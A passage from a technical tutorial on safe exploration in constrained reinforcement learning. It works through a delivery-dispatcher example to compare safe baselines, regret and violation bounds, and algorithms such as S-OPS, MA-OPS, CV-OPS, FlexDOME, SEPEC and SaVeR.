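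The theorem applies when d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8 and T ≥ 1/(dρ). The algorithm must keep every episode safe with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem with these margins, where δ ≤ 1/16. For any such algorithm, there is a problem on which regret of the stated order occurs with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ. The dispatcher's ρ of 0.20 is above the limit of 1/8. That limit keeps the costs of X and Y between 3/8 and 3/4, where the proof's estimate of how quickly the data separate them is valid.

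This lower bound, like the one for reward floors, is a poor guide to the size of the loss. For the margins in the tables, the proof guarantees a loss of only 0.4 from the swapped actions, while 1/(dρ) is 500.

An earlier lower bound on expected regret in bandits, from Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), seems harsher. As Zuo and Stradi describe it, the bound contains a term of order (1 − r)/d² once T is large enough, where r is the baseline's average reward. For the dispatcher, 1/d² is 400 and 1/(dρ) is 100. The results don't conflict, because no policy in Pacchiano and colleagues' construction has a larger margin than the baseline, so d = ρ and the two expressions depend on the margin in the same way. A loss proportional to 1/d² is therefore unavoidable if the baseline already has the largest margin of any policy, but not if a safer policy exists for the learner to find.

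According to Zuo and Stradi, Stradi and colleagues had already proved the √T/ρ part for every algorithm whose total hard violation grows more slowly than √T. A dispatcher who hopes to avoid this loss by tolerating a few violations would therefore have to let the total violation grow at least as fast as √T.

### The baseline's reward matters too

Pacchiano and colleagues multiply 1/d² by a factor that is smaller for a baseline with higher reward. The bounds in the table don't reflect this because their proofs assume that every baseline episode has the largest possible loss. Uniform choice loses 0.10 a day rather than 1. Using that loss would reduce the baseline's part of the S-OPS bound from 2,000 to 200, though it would be about 4,000 with the constants restored.

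Let G be the reward gap between the best permitted policy and the baseline. Suppose the dispatcher wants to run the best permitted policy, and its pessimistic cost is 0.30 + u, where u is the remaining uncertainty. The mixing rule gives λ = u/(u + d), so the expected loss per day is

G × u/(u + d)

When u is much smaller than d, this is close to u × G/d, so the regret from caution depends on the ratio of the reward gap to the margin. The next table compares uniform choice with two other baselines, supposing the dispatcher knew the costs of B and C.

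| Baseline | G | d | G/d | Daily loss, u = 0.70 | Daily loss, u = 0.10 | Daily loss, u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.017 |
| Route C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Route B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.009 |

Route C has four times the margin of uniform choice, but is a worse baseline than uniform choice until u falls below 0.025. This wouldn't happen within 10,000 days. Even if the dispatcher had followed the best permitted policy on every one of those days, u would be about 0.037. A dispatcher mixing with uniform choice would then still choose uniformly on 42% of days and lose 0.042 a day, compared with 0.046 for C and 0.027 for B.

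MA-OPS selects a new baseline by its margin, not its reward, so it could switch to route C. Its bound would still hold, but the switch would leave this dispatcher worse off over any run of realistic length.

Zheng and Ratliff's bound for C-UCRL does depend on the reward, because it contains the difference in reward between the best permitted policy and another safe policy, divided by the difference in their costs. If the other policy is uniform choice, this ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2, the same as G/d, because the best permitted policy's cost equals the limit.

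### Why the ratio can't fall below 1

No baseline for this dispatcher can have a ratio below 1. The reason is a standard result in optimisation called Lagrangian duality. It replaces the limit with a price μ on each unit of cost, so that a policy's score is

R(π) + μ(τ − C(π))

Bura and colleagues note that CMDPs have no duality gap. This means that at the right penalty, called the constraint's optimal multiplier, the highest score any policy can get equals the reward of the best permitted policy. For the dispatcher this multiplier is 1, the penalty at which A and B tied in the first section. It is also the rate at which the best permitted reward rises when the limit is loosened slightly. Raising τ from 0.30 to 0.31 would let the dispatcher take A on 27.5% of days and earn 0.61 instead of 0.60.

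Since no policy scores more than R(π*), every policy satisfies

R(π*) − R(π) ≥ μ(τ − C(π))

For a baseline, the left side is G and the bracket on the right is its true margin. The known margin d is at most the true margin, so G/d is at least μ. Route B reaches the minimum of 1 because it is one of the two routes in the best permitted policy. Uniform choice and route C have higher ratios because they use C or D, whose rewards are too low for their costs.

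By the same inequality, the multiplier μ can't exceed the ratio of any safe policy with a positive margin, so route C alone shows that μ is at most 1.5. If the dispatcher knew only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that some policy has a margin of 0.20, the upper bound would be 1/ρ, or 5. Much of the pessimism in worst-case bounds comes from using this looser value. In Zuo and Stradi's example of an action just above the threshold, staying 0.10 below the limit reduces reward by 0.5, so each unit of caution lowers reward five times as much as it does for the dispatcher.

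An experiment by Bura and colleagues suggests that the baseline's reward matters in practice. They ran DOPE with several baselines, each intended to be the best policy under some tighter limit on cost. Baselines closer to the real limit gave lower regret, even though their smaller margins made √T/d larger, probably because they also earned more reward. Tightening a limit loses more reward per unit the further it goes, so for baselines of this type, G/d never rises as the margin shrinks. The differences in regret were modest, and Bura and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of baseline isn't crucial. But all their baselines were the best available at their level of cost, and uniform choice isn't. At a cost of 0.25, the dispatcher could earn 0.55 by taking A on one day in eight and B otherwise, if the routes' costs were known.

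## What if the baseline is weak, or no safe policy is known?

Uniform choice gives the dispatcher a margin of 0.05, but a dispatcher who knew that C and D are the gentle routes could have a margin of 0.20. A learner can use a weak baseline like this to find a stronger one. Misjudging the baseline's cost is a more serious problem, and a learner with no baseline has to accept some constraint violation at the start.

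### Searching for a larger margin

MA-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, ignores reward at first and looks only for a policy with a large margin. Its first candidate is uniform choice, with a pessimistic cost of 1. The search then goes as follows:

1. Toss a coin with the S-OPS mixing probability λ, and run either the baseline or the candidate for the whole episode. If the baseline comes up, change nothing and toss again in the next episode.
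2. If the candidate ran, update the cost estimates. Find the policy with the largest margin under optimistic costs. This policy is the new candidate, and its optimistic margin, M, is the estimate of the Slater margin ρ.
3. If the baseline margin d is at least M/2, stop and keep the baseline.
4. Otherwise, compute the candidate's pessimistic cost w. If its known margin, τ − w, is at least M/2, stop and make it the new baseline.
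5. Otherwise, recalculate λ from w and go back to step 1.

The mixing rule keeps every episode of the search within the limit, in the same sense as for S-OPS, which takes over afterwards.

As long as the confidence bounds hold, the final baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2. Optimistic costs are then never above the true ones, so M is never below ρ, and the search stops only when a known margin reaches M/2. If the learner used plain averages instead, it could not tell lucky early trips from safe routes, and unlucky trips could make M too small and end the search with a poor baseline.

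Half is a compromise. A dispatcher who insisted on 90% of M would need about 40 times as many trips on C and D.

### Why 25 informative days can take 100

An episode is informative if the candidate ran. While the search continues, the candidate's known margin is below M/2, so the gap between M and the known margin is more than ρ/2. This gap comes from uncertainty about costs. Over n informative episodes, the gaps add up to more than nρ/2, but their sum is also of order √n, so n is at most of order 1/ρ². For the dispatcher, that is 25 episodes if we drop the constants.

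The learner spends most of its time waiting for the coin. It runs the baseline λ/(1 − λ) times on average before each informative episode, and the mixing rule makes this average equal to (w − τ)/d whenever w is above τ. Since w − τ is never larger than the gap, the waits total at most about √n/d episodes. With n = 1/ρ², this is 1/(dρ), or 100 episodes for the dispatcher.

The waits get shorter as the candidate's pessimistic cost falls, and they disappear once it reaches 0.30. Assuming the longest possible wait, about 1/d = 20 days, before every informative day would give a cruder count of 500.

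### From uniform choice to C and D

The constants matter a lot here. The search always picks the route with the lowest optimistic cost. If we use the earlier confidence bounds for 10,000 days and the observed averages match the true costs, it stops choosing A after about 22 informative trips and B after about 260. It uses the rest of its informative days on C and D.

After about 1,600 trips each on C and D, the uncertainty in the cost of each is 0.067. A policy that splits its days between them has an optimistic cost of 0.033 and a pessimistic cost of 0.167. M is then 0.267 and the known margin is 0.133, exactly half of M, so the search ends. The dispatcher has a new baseline with more than twice the old margin. A completely unknown candidate could now run on about one day in six instead of one in 15.

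This takes about 6,000 days, made up of 3,500 informative days and 2,500 days of uniform choice. The search earns about 1,200 less reward than the best permitted policy would, mostly because C and D earn so little. Choosing uniformly for the same 6,000 days would earn 600 less than the best permitted policy.

Some of the slowness is avoidable. Uniform choice visits all four routes, but MA-OPS doesn't use the data from baseline days. This simplifies the proof, because each informative run then depends only on earlier informative runs, though a dispatcher would want to use all the data.

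### Estimating the baseline's cost

So far the dispatcher has had a valid bound of 0.25 on the cost of uniform choice. Liu and colleagues show that OptPess-LP still works when a baseline is known to be strictly safe but its cost is unknown. The algorithm needs only a number between the baseline's true cost and the threshold, which the learner can estimate by running the baseline for a while.

Let ĉ be the average cost over k runs. For one-step episodes, the error is at most

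e = √(ln(2T/δ) / k)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner stops when τ − ĉ is at least 3e, and supplies ĉ + e as the bound. The factor of 3 ensures that the learner keeps at least half of the true margin. If x is τ − ĉ, the margin it can claim is x − e and the true margin is at most x + e. When x is 3e, these are 2e and 4e.

With bounds that hold over 100,000 days, this typically takes about 55,000 days for uniform choice, but only 3,400 for a baseline of driving C every day. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a weak baseline also takes longer to measure.

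In longer tasks, the published formula divides the error by √H. That looks too optimistic, since the total cost of an episode can vary by as much as H. Multiplying the error by H would be more cautious but would require many more runs.

Like Zheng and Ratliff's heuristic of running the baseline until its estimate passes, the method takes for granted that the baseline is safe.

### When uniform choice really costs 0.32

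Suppose the council hires a second road crew without telling the dispatcher. The second crew works on 28% of nights, half of them on C and half on D, and never on the same route as the first crew. The costs of C and D each rise from 0.10 to 0.24. The four costs now total 1.28, so uniform choice costs 0.32, but the dispatcher still believes that it costs at most 0.25.

On a day when the dispatcher simply chooses uniformly, the expected cost is 0.02 over the limit. Under S-OPS it can be worse. If the candidate is to drive A every day and its pessimistic cost is 1, the mixture has an expected cost of

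(14/15) × 0.32 + (1/15) × 0.60 = 0.339

If the baseline's true cost is above the supplied bound by x, the mixing rule guarantees only a cost of at most τ + λx instead of τ, which is 0.365 here. This can happen even when the baseline is safe. If uniform choice cost 0.28 and the dispatcher supplied a bound of 0.25, the baseline would be within the limit, but mixing it with A in these proportions would give a cost of 0.301, which is above the limit.

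OptPess-LP fails differently because it keeps running the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below 0.275, which can't happen when the true cost is 0.32 and the confidence bounds hold. It therefore runs uniform choice forever, exceeding the limit by 0.02 each day, even after the data show that driving B every day would be safe. The estimation method's stopping condition is also never met, so the learner spends the entire run measuring an unsafe policy.

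MA-OPS might recover, although Zuo and Stradi don't claim this. It calculates the new baseline's cost bound from data, so a mistake about the old baseline doesn't carry over. In this example, it would eventually settle on B. But a larger mistake could end the search too soon. If the dispatcher claimed that uniform choice had a cost of only 0.15, the supposed margin would be 0.15, and step 3 would keep the unsafe baseline as soon as M fell to 0.30.

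By Hoeffding's inequality, the dispatcher would need about 3,700 days of uniform choice to establish with 95% confidence that a cost of 0.32 is above the 0.30 threshold. By then the dispatcher would have damaged about 75 more loads than the rule allows. Establishing that the cost is above the supplied bound of 0.25 would take only about 300 days. That would show that the one-crew fact, on which the safety argument rests, is wrong, though not that the baseline is unsafe. Testing the supplied bound is therefore much better than waiting for evidence that the cost exceeds the threshold.

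### Tightening the limit at first

Now suppose the dispatcher has no baseline. A competitor who uses the same four routes says, truthfully, that it damages only 10% of its loads, but won't say how. The dispatcher now knows that a safe policy exists and what its damage rate is, but not which policy it is.

Liu and colleagues designed OptPess-PrimalDual for this case. In episode t it uses a cost limit of τ − sₜ instead of τ, where the tightening sₜ shrinks roughly like 1/√t. At first there may be no policy that meets the tighter limit, so the algorithm penalizes cost with a weight, like μ in the last section, and runs the policy with the best score under optimistic rewards and costs. It raises the weight for later episodes if the estimated cost is above the tightened limit and lowers it if the estimate is below. The weight starts at zero, so cost doesn't affect the choice of policy in the first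 episode.

The tightening keeps the violation from growing. Because the algorithm uses optimistic costs, it underestimates its policies' costs, and over T episodes these errors can add up to order √T. The values of sₜ also add up to order √T, and Liu and colleagues make them large enough to cover the errors. The remaining violation is a constant that depends on the early episodes and not on T.

This is a bound on the net total, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones.

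The constant is also very large. With four routes and δ = 0.05, the formula tightens the limit of 0.30 by about 30 on the first day. The tightening takes about 50,000 days to fall to 0.20, the point at which driving C every day would first meet the tightened limit, and about 215,000 days to fall to 0.10. The proof allows a violation of 0.70 on each of those days, or about 150,000 in total. The true total should be far lower, because a large tightening quickly raises the penalty and pushes the dispatcher towards routes that count less against the limit, but "bounded" here means only that the total eventually stops growing.

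### Finding a baseline by trial and error

Stradi and colleagues use a stricter measure. Their algorithm CV-OPS requires only that some policy with a positive margin exists. It first looks for a baseline while allowing violations, then runs S-OPS with that baseline.

Two learning algorithms run the search together. One chooses policies to reduce cost, and the other chooses how much weight to put on each constraint, to focus on the one with the least slack. With a single constraint, the second algorithm is unnecessary. The search stops once the total observed slack outweighs both algorithms' possible losses and the uncertainty in the data.

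The new baseline is a random choice among all the policies from the search, including the bad ones. Suppose the dispatcher drove A on 5% of the search days, B on 15%, and C and D on 40% each. Repeating the policy from a randomly chosen search day has an expected cost of 0.14. The learner can bound this cost from its records because it is the average cost of the policies already used in the search. With high probability, the margin that CV-OPS assigns to this baseline is at least ρ/2 and no larger than the true margin.

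The total hard violation, which counts unsafe episodes without letting safe ones cancel them, is at most of order 1/ρ⁴, however long the run. For the dispatcher, 1/ρ⁴ is 625. With high probability, all the violations happen during the search, because S-OPS keeps every later episode safe. The fourth power comes from a logarithmic factor in the loss of the policy-choosing algorithm. Without that factor, the search would take on the order of 1/ρ² episodes.

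The bound on the length of the search again depends heavily on constants. One of its terms depends only on δ, and at δ = 0.05 this term alone brings the bound to more than 570 million days with the fourth power and about 24,000 days with the square.

If no policy has any margin, CV-OPS has no baseline to find. Stradi and colleagues' SV-OPS handles this case by running the candidate from S-OPS every time, without mixing. It needs only one policy that satisfies the constraint, but its hard violation can grow like √T.

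### A safe result from unsafe learning

Some learners only need to produce a safe policy at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes this takes. They want a policy that earns within ε of the best permitted policy and has zero violation, a requirement they call strict feasibility. Leaving out logarithms, their algorithm needs an order of

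|S||A|H⁵ / (ε²ρ²)

episodes. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, the number falls to |S||A|H³/ε². For the dispatcher with ε = 0.05, these come to 40,000 and 1,600. The theorem assumes that the learner knows rewards and costs and has to learn only the transitions, which would leave this dispatcher with nothing to learn. Liu, Li and Yang say that the results extend easily to unknown rewards and costs.

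The factor of 1/ρ² comes from strictly requiring the final policy to be under the limit. To ensure this, the algorithm aims slightly below the limit, by an amount Δ. Mixing the safest policy into the best one can create this slack. The safest policy needs a share of Δ/ρ in the mixture, which loses at most HΔ/ρ in reward. To keep that loss below ε/2, Δ can be at most ρε/(2H), or 0.005 for the dispatcher. A smaller Δ requires more precise cost estimates, and the number of episodes grows like 1/Δ².

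Zero violation applies to the policy the algorithm returns, which is a random choice among all the policies it ran. The dispatcher in the earlier example had an expected cost of 0.40 on Monday and 0.20 on Tuesday. Tossing a coin to choose between the two days' policies gives an expected cost of 0.30, exactly the limit, even though Monday's policy exceeded it. Similarly, the returned policy is safe whenever the net violation over the run is zero. Safe episodes cancel unsafe ones during learning, so the result does not protect the people affected on the unsafe days.

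The number of episodes matches an earlier lower bound for learners that can query a simulator about any state and action. Learning from ordinary episodes is therefore no harder in order of magnitude, although a learner that uses a simulator causes no real harm while learning. The algorithm needs ρ as an input.

### Shrinking margins without cancellation

Methods that penalize cost with a Lagrange multiplier tend to oscillate. The multiplier rises until the policy is too cautious, then falls until it is unsafe. Net violation can hide this because cautious episodes offset unsafe ones. Hard violation counts only the amount by which each episode exceeds the cost limit, so it grows every time the policy becomes unsafe.

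*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that damps the swings. It adds a bonus for policies that randomise and a penalty for large Lagrange multipliers, and both fade over time. Like OptPess-PrimalDual, it starts with a tightened limit and relaxes it.

In OptPess-PrimalDual, the sum of the tightenings has to cover the sum of the errors, whereas in FlexDOME each episode's tightening has to cover that episode's error, because later caution can't offset an earlier violation. Zuo and colleagues prove that FlexDOME's total hard violation is then constant apart from logarithmic factors. FlexDOME doesn't need a safe policy, but it needs to know a margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints.

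The errors shrink slowly, so the tightening shrinks only like 1/t^(1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. Even with a leading constant of 1 and no logarithms, the dispatcher would need a million days to bring it down to 0.10, half the Slater margin. Until then, the proof allows a violation of up to H in every episode. This caution also reduces reward. The regret bound grows like T^(5/6), which is about 2,150 at 10,000 days, more than twice what uniform choice would lose.

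Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated tasks with 20 states, five actions and five steps, using five random seeds. Its violation stayed near zero, while that of two other primal-dual methods kept growing. When they removed the bonus and penalty, the oscillations came back. But they multiplied the tightening by 0.00001 because the theoretical values were too conservative. The experiment is therefore good evidence for damping, but it provides little evidence about whether the schedule that the theorem requires is usable in practice.

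The table compares the five methods that start without a known safe policy.

| Algorithm | What it has to know | Violation while learning | Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-OPS | A safe policy exists | Order √T | No |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy | Constant | Yes |
| CV-OPS | Some policy has a positive margin | Constant, order 1/ρ⁴ | No |
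| Liu, Li and Yang | ρ | Net total of zero by the end of the run | Yes |
| FlexDOME | A margin that some policy achieves | Constant, apart from logarithms | No |

### What a known baseline is worth

The MA-OPS search can be used to quantify the value of a baseline. Days spent running the baseline don't affect the search, so a dispatcher without a baseline could run the same search using the candidate every day. With the earlier confidence bounds, that dispatcher would finish in about 3,500 days instead of 6,000.

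About 22 of those days would be spent driving A, exceeding the limit by 0.30 each time. B, C and D are within the limit, so the hard violation would total about 7. Afterwards, both dispatchers would have the same new baseline and could run S-OPS without any violation.

For this dispatcher, knowing that uniform choice is safe prevents a total violation of about 7 and adds about 2,500 days to the search. The dispatcher couldn't know beforehand that the violation would be so small, since any of the four routes might have damaged every load. But even in the worst case, the violation that a known baseline prevents would occur only during the search, whose length depends on T only through logarithms.

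## How much does a random baseline teach the learner?

The last section's search for a stronger baseline discarded everything the dispatcher observed on days when it chose uniformly at random. A learner that keeps those records gets data from its baseline as well as safety. The usefulness of the data depends on the baseline's coverage, which is how often it visits the states and actions the learner needs data about.

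A dispatcher who drives C every day for 400 days learns C's cost fairly accurately and learns nothing about the other three routes. Uniform choice over the same period gives about 100 trips on each route. For B, whose cost is 0.20, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed average and the true cost) is then

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04

This is only slightly less than the baseline margin of 0.05, and the average would be off by more than that margin about one time in five. So 400 days are enough to see that A is far over the limit, since its cost is six standard errors above 0.30, but they give only a rough estimate of B's cost. By Hoeffding's inequality, the dispatcher would need about 150 trips on B, or 600 days of uniform choice, to establish with 95% confidence that B's cost is below 0.30.

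### Judging policies that nobody has run

Data on every route also let the dispatcher estimate the cost of a policy before trying it. Inverse propensity scoring weights each day by the probability of choosing that day's route under the new policy, divided by the probability of choosing it under the policy that collected the data. To evaluate the mix of 25% A and 75% B from 400 uniform days, the dispatcher gives each A day a weight of 1 and each B day a weight of 3, and ignores the rest. About 60 of the 100 A days and 20 of the 100 B days involve damage, so the estimate is (60 × 1 + 20 × 3)/400 = 0.30, which is the correct cost, with a standard error of about 0.036.

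If the old policy never used a route, computing the weight would require dividing by zero. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) point out in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* that the method can fail badly when the data leave out actions the new policy takes.

Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, score a policy's coverage by 1/π(a), where π(a) is the probability of its least likely action, so a lower score means better coverage. Choosing uniformly among four routes scores 4, lower than any other policy, while driving C every day scores infinity. Zhu and Kveton also see an advantage in collecting data with a fixed policy. An adaptive learner's records can be biased, because if it abandons B after two unlucky trips, it never makes the trips that would correct B's average.

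A deterministic baseline can still use its margin for exploration. If the dispatcher knew that C's cost was 0.10, the mixing rule would allow an untested candidate on 0.20/0.90, or 22%, of days. Over 400 days, that would give about 30 trips on each of the other routes. Uniform choice has a quarter of C's margin but gives more than three times as much data on each of those routes.

### One path in 1,024

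This advantage can disappear in longer tasks. Suppose a trip passes through five junctions with four exits each, and every combination of exits is a different path. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 paths, so a driver who picks exits uniformly at random takes a given path once in 1,024 runs on average. Collecting 100 observations of that path would take about 102,400 runs, or 280 years of daily trips. After 1,000 runs, there is still a 38% chance that the driver has never taken that path.

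Random choice becomes inefficient when the early exits determine which junctions the driver sees later, not simply because the trip is long. If every exit from one junction leads to the same next junction, and the damage on a trip is the sum of the damage at each exit, the driver has only 20 exits to learn about. Each run gives data on five of them, so 400 runs give about 100 observations of each exit.

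Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi (2023), in *A Doubly Robust Approach to Sparse Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on how much worse uniform choice can be than a well-designed exploratory policy. They study tasks in which a long list of features describes each state and action, but only a few of the features matter. Their measure of coverage, σ, is how much the features vary in the direction that a policy explores least. Write p for the highest probability that the exploratory policy gives to any action in any state. Then

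σ(uniform) ≥ σ(exploratory) / (p|A|)ᴴ

With four actions and five steps, the divisor is 1,024 if the exploratory policy is ever certain of its action, and 32 if it never gives any action a probability above 50%. The possible loss grows exponentially with the number of steps.

This is a worst case, and the lemma doesn't show that uniform choice always does so badly. If only one of the 1,024 paths matters, a policy that always takes it collects data on it 1,024 times as fast as uniform choice does. But if all the paths are separate and matter equally, no policy can cover the rarest of them better than uniform choice. Kim and colleagues note that an exploratory policy may itself be close to uniform. With p = 0.3, the divisor is only 2.5 for five steps, but more than 9,000 for 50 steps.

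Kim and colleagues consider a good exploratory policy as hard to design as the learning algorithm, so they built an algorithm that doesn't need such a policy. Its regret bound is inversely proportional to coverage. They also prove that when uniform choice covers the features too poorly, any algorithm's worst-case regret can grow with the square root of the total number of features, including the irrelevant ones.

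### Exploring with a purpose

Suppose at each of the five junctions one exit leads onward and the other three lead harmlessly back to the depot. A driver who picks exits at random completes the trip once in 1,024 runs on average. A driver who remembers which exits lead onward can return to the furthest junction found so far and try a new exit there. This driver completes the trip within 20 runs, because there are only 20 exits to try.

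Both drivers are perfectly safe, so we can't tell from a safety guarantee for random behaviour how quickly a learner will learn from it. The second driver uses directed exploration, choosing where to collect more data based on the data collected so far. Xu and colleagues' algorithm does something similar when it follows the baseline back to the state where it last stopped exploring.

Directed exploration concentrates trips on a few paths, so it needs a margin in case those paths are dangerous. In long tasks, uniform choice may leave a large margin. Suppose the road crew always works on the last stretch of one of the 1,024 paths, and no two paths share a last stretch. Uniform choice then has an expected cost of about 0.001, which leaves a margin of 0.299, so the mixing rule allows an untested candidate on 30% of days. In 1,000 days, the dispatcher could make about 300 trips on a path of particular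 interest, compared with about one under uniform choice alone.

### Why uniform noise is usually a poor addition

A common way to collect data with a safe policy is to follow it most of the time and choose actions uniformly at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton show that this generally isn't the best design. Their safety rule requires the data-collecting policy to earn at least a fraction α of what the current policy earns, whatever the true rewards are. Since all the reward might come from a single action, the data-collecting policy must give every action at least α times its probability under the current policy.

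In their example, the current policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and α is 0.8. The minimum probabilities are therefore 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. The most uniform noise that the floor allows is 45%, which gives

0.55 × (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) + 0.45 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (0.205, 0.315, 0.48)

The probabilities (0.26, 0.26, 0.48) also add up to 1 and meet every minimum. In 1,000 rounds, the least-used action gets about 260 trials instead of 205, or 27% more, with the same guarantee.

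Zhu and Kveton find the better policy with a method they call water-filling. It starts from the minimum probabilities, which sum to 0.80, and gives the remaining 0.20 to whichever action has the least. Raising the first action from 0.08 to 0.24 uses 0.16. The method then splits the last 0.04 between the first two actions, which brings both to 0.26. Uniform noise wastes some of its probability on the third action, which already has more data than the others.

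Uniform noise is still optimal when the current policy uses at most two different probabilities, or when the floor is loose enough. A deterministic policy meets the first condition because every action has a probability of 0 or 1. If the dispatcher drives C every day and may divert 10% of days, dividing those days equally among A, B and D is optimal without further information.

With a cost limit, the waste can be larger. Suppose the dispatcher knows the costs of A, C and D, uses C as a baseline, and needs data only on B. Uniform noise also sends vans down A, which uses up margin but gives no useful data. If B's pessimistic cost is 1, the limit lets the dispatcher choose uniformly on 57% of days, so vans take B on 14% of days. Without A, they could take B on 22%.

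### Collecting data for a particular question

Wan and colleagues go further with SEPEC (Safe Exploration for Policy Evaluation and Comparison), a framework that designs the data collection specifically to test whether a proposed policy is better than the current one. In a toy example with three actions, the current policy chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the proposed policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The third action can't affect the comparison because both policies choose it equally often, but choosing actions uniformly at random would use a third of the trials on it.

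The table extends the example by adding a reward floor of 80% of the current policy's reward. It uses the worst-case measure that Wan and colleagues minimise. Each action contributes the squared difference between the two policies' probabilities of choosing it, divided by the probability of choosing it during data collection.

| How the firm collects data | Probabilities | Rounds needed, relative to the best | Meets the floor? |
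|---|---|---|---|
| Best design with no floor | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | No |
| Uniform choice | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.50 | No |
| Best design with the floor | 0.32, 0.28, 0.40 | 1.67 | Yes |
| Current policy with 60% uniform noise | 0.36, 0.24, 0.40 | 1.74 | Yes |
| Current policy with 20% uniform noise | 0.39, 0.15, 0.47 | 2.35 | Yes |

A firm that allows a 20% loss can choose uniformly at random in 60% of its rounds without breaching the floor, and at that level random choice does nearly as well as the best safe design. The firm might naturally randomize in only 20% of rounds to match the allowed loss, but this is much too cautious.

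Wan and colleagues' main bandit experiment had ten actions and 500 rounds, with results averaged over 2,000 runs. SEPEC's losses from breaking the floor were negligible, and it was more accurate than the two other safe methods, including Zhu and Kveton's design. Uniform choice was slightly more accurate than SEPEC when the firm would tolerate only a very small loss, but Wan and colleagues describe it as fairly risky. Splitting rounds evenly between the old and new policies was also risky. Similarly, uniform choice needs fewer rounds than the best safe design in the table only because it ignores the floor.

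Uniform choice is still safe for the dispatcher despite these results, because of the one-crew fact. The firm in the experiment had no such protection, and its current policy could earn considerably more than uniform choice.

### When the informative action is the unsafe one

Even the best design may be unable to collect enough data. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) estimates the value of a policy in multi-step tasks while keeping a separate safety score from falling far below that of a deterministic baseline. The algorithm departs from the baseline only when it has built up enough safety budget. During the first √K of K episodes (100 out of 10,000, for example), it uses this budget for a separate exploration policy, which helps it learn the safety scores. In later episodes, it uses the budget for the actions that contribute most to the uncertainty of the value estimate.

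The paper gives an example with three actions in which no algorithm can both reach the target error rate and stay safe. The baseline action has a safety score of 0.5 and an almost constant reward. The second action is slightly safer and equally predictable. The third has a safety score of zero, and its reward varies widely, so it needs by far the most trials. If the policy under evaluation uses all three equally, the ideal plan would spend 89% of trials on the third action. But if the average safety score may fall at most 10% below the baseline's, the learner can spend at most 25% of its trials on the third action, even if it takes the second action the rest of the time.

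In simulations where safe data collection was feasible, SaVeR made more accurate estimates than SEPEC on bandit problems with 11 and 30 actions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SEPEC took the safe action more often than necessary.

### From a random walk to the cheapest route

A designer doesn't have to choose between a fully random policy and a deterministic one. Lebichot, Guex and colleagues (2018), in *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration*, describe a family of policies that runs continuously from one to the other. A number called the temperature controls the randomness. The policy minimises

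expected cost + temperature × relative entropy

where relative entropy measures how far the path probabilities are from those of a reference random walk, which usually picks uniformly among the exits at each junction. In the solution, each path's probability is proportional to its probability in the random walk times exp(−cost/temperature). The driver can follow this policy one junction at a time.

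For the dispatcher's four routes, the policies look like this:

| Temperature | A | B | C and D, each | Expected cost | Trips on A in 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 17% | 26% | 28% | 0.21 | 69 |
| 0.26 | 5% | 24% | 35% | 0.15 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 6% | 47% | 0.11 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature increases the margin but reduces the data on A. If the limit were 0.15 instead of 0.30, uniform choice would exceed it, and the policy at temperature 0.26 would be the permitted policy closest to uniform choice, as measured by relative entropy. Other policies are better for some purposes. Driving C on two thirds of days and choosing uniformly on the rest also reaches the 0.15 limit. It uses A more often (8% of days instead of 5%) but B less often (8% instead of 24%).

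The formula assumes that the costs are known. A learner would have to estimate them, and at a low temperature it might rarely retry a route with unlucky early results. The constraints that Lebichot and colleagues add fix the probabilities of steps that the environment controls, and are unrelated to harm.

### When noise does the exploring

In some systems, the environment supplies the variety that a random policy would otherwise have to create. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a controller that has to keep a one-dimensional quantity, such as the temperature of a room, within a safe range. It changes according to

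next position = a × position + b × control + noise

Suppose the position is the number of degrees above the target, and the expected next position is a times the current position plus b times the control, where a and b are unknown. If the control is always −0.8 times the position, the expected next position is half the current one both when a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and when a = 0.7 and b = 0.25. No learner can distinguish these two cases from this controller's data, however much there is, so an unconstrained learner would have to vary the control deliberately and accept somewhat worse performance.

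Suppose a rule also requires the expected next temperature to be within 1 degree of the target. If noise leaves the room 4 degrees too warm, the usual control of −3.2 would leave it 2 degrees too warm on average, which breaks the rule. To be safe in both cases, the controller has to cool at least as strongly as −7.2. At −7.2, the expected next temperature is on target in the first case and 1 degree too warm in the second, so the next reading helps to distinguish them. Safety already requires this correction, so the controller gets the information without changing the control further.

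This works only if the noise is large enough. If the noise never exceeded 1 degree, the room would never be more than 2 degrees from the target, and the usual control would always satisfy the rule. Schiffer and Janson call the effect "free exploration" and prove that it can offset the extra regret caused by uncertainty under a safety constraint. Their regret bound is of order √T when the noise can take sufficiently extreme values, compared with T^(2/3) for a broader class of noise. Over 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 100 and about 460. Schiffer and Janson prove their results only for one-dimensional systems, but they expect many of them to extend to higher dimensions.

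Chance does not help the dispatcher in this way, because bad luck on route C can damage a load but never puts a van on route A.

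## What if one bad step cannot be undone?

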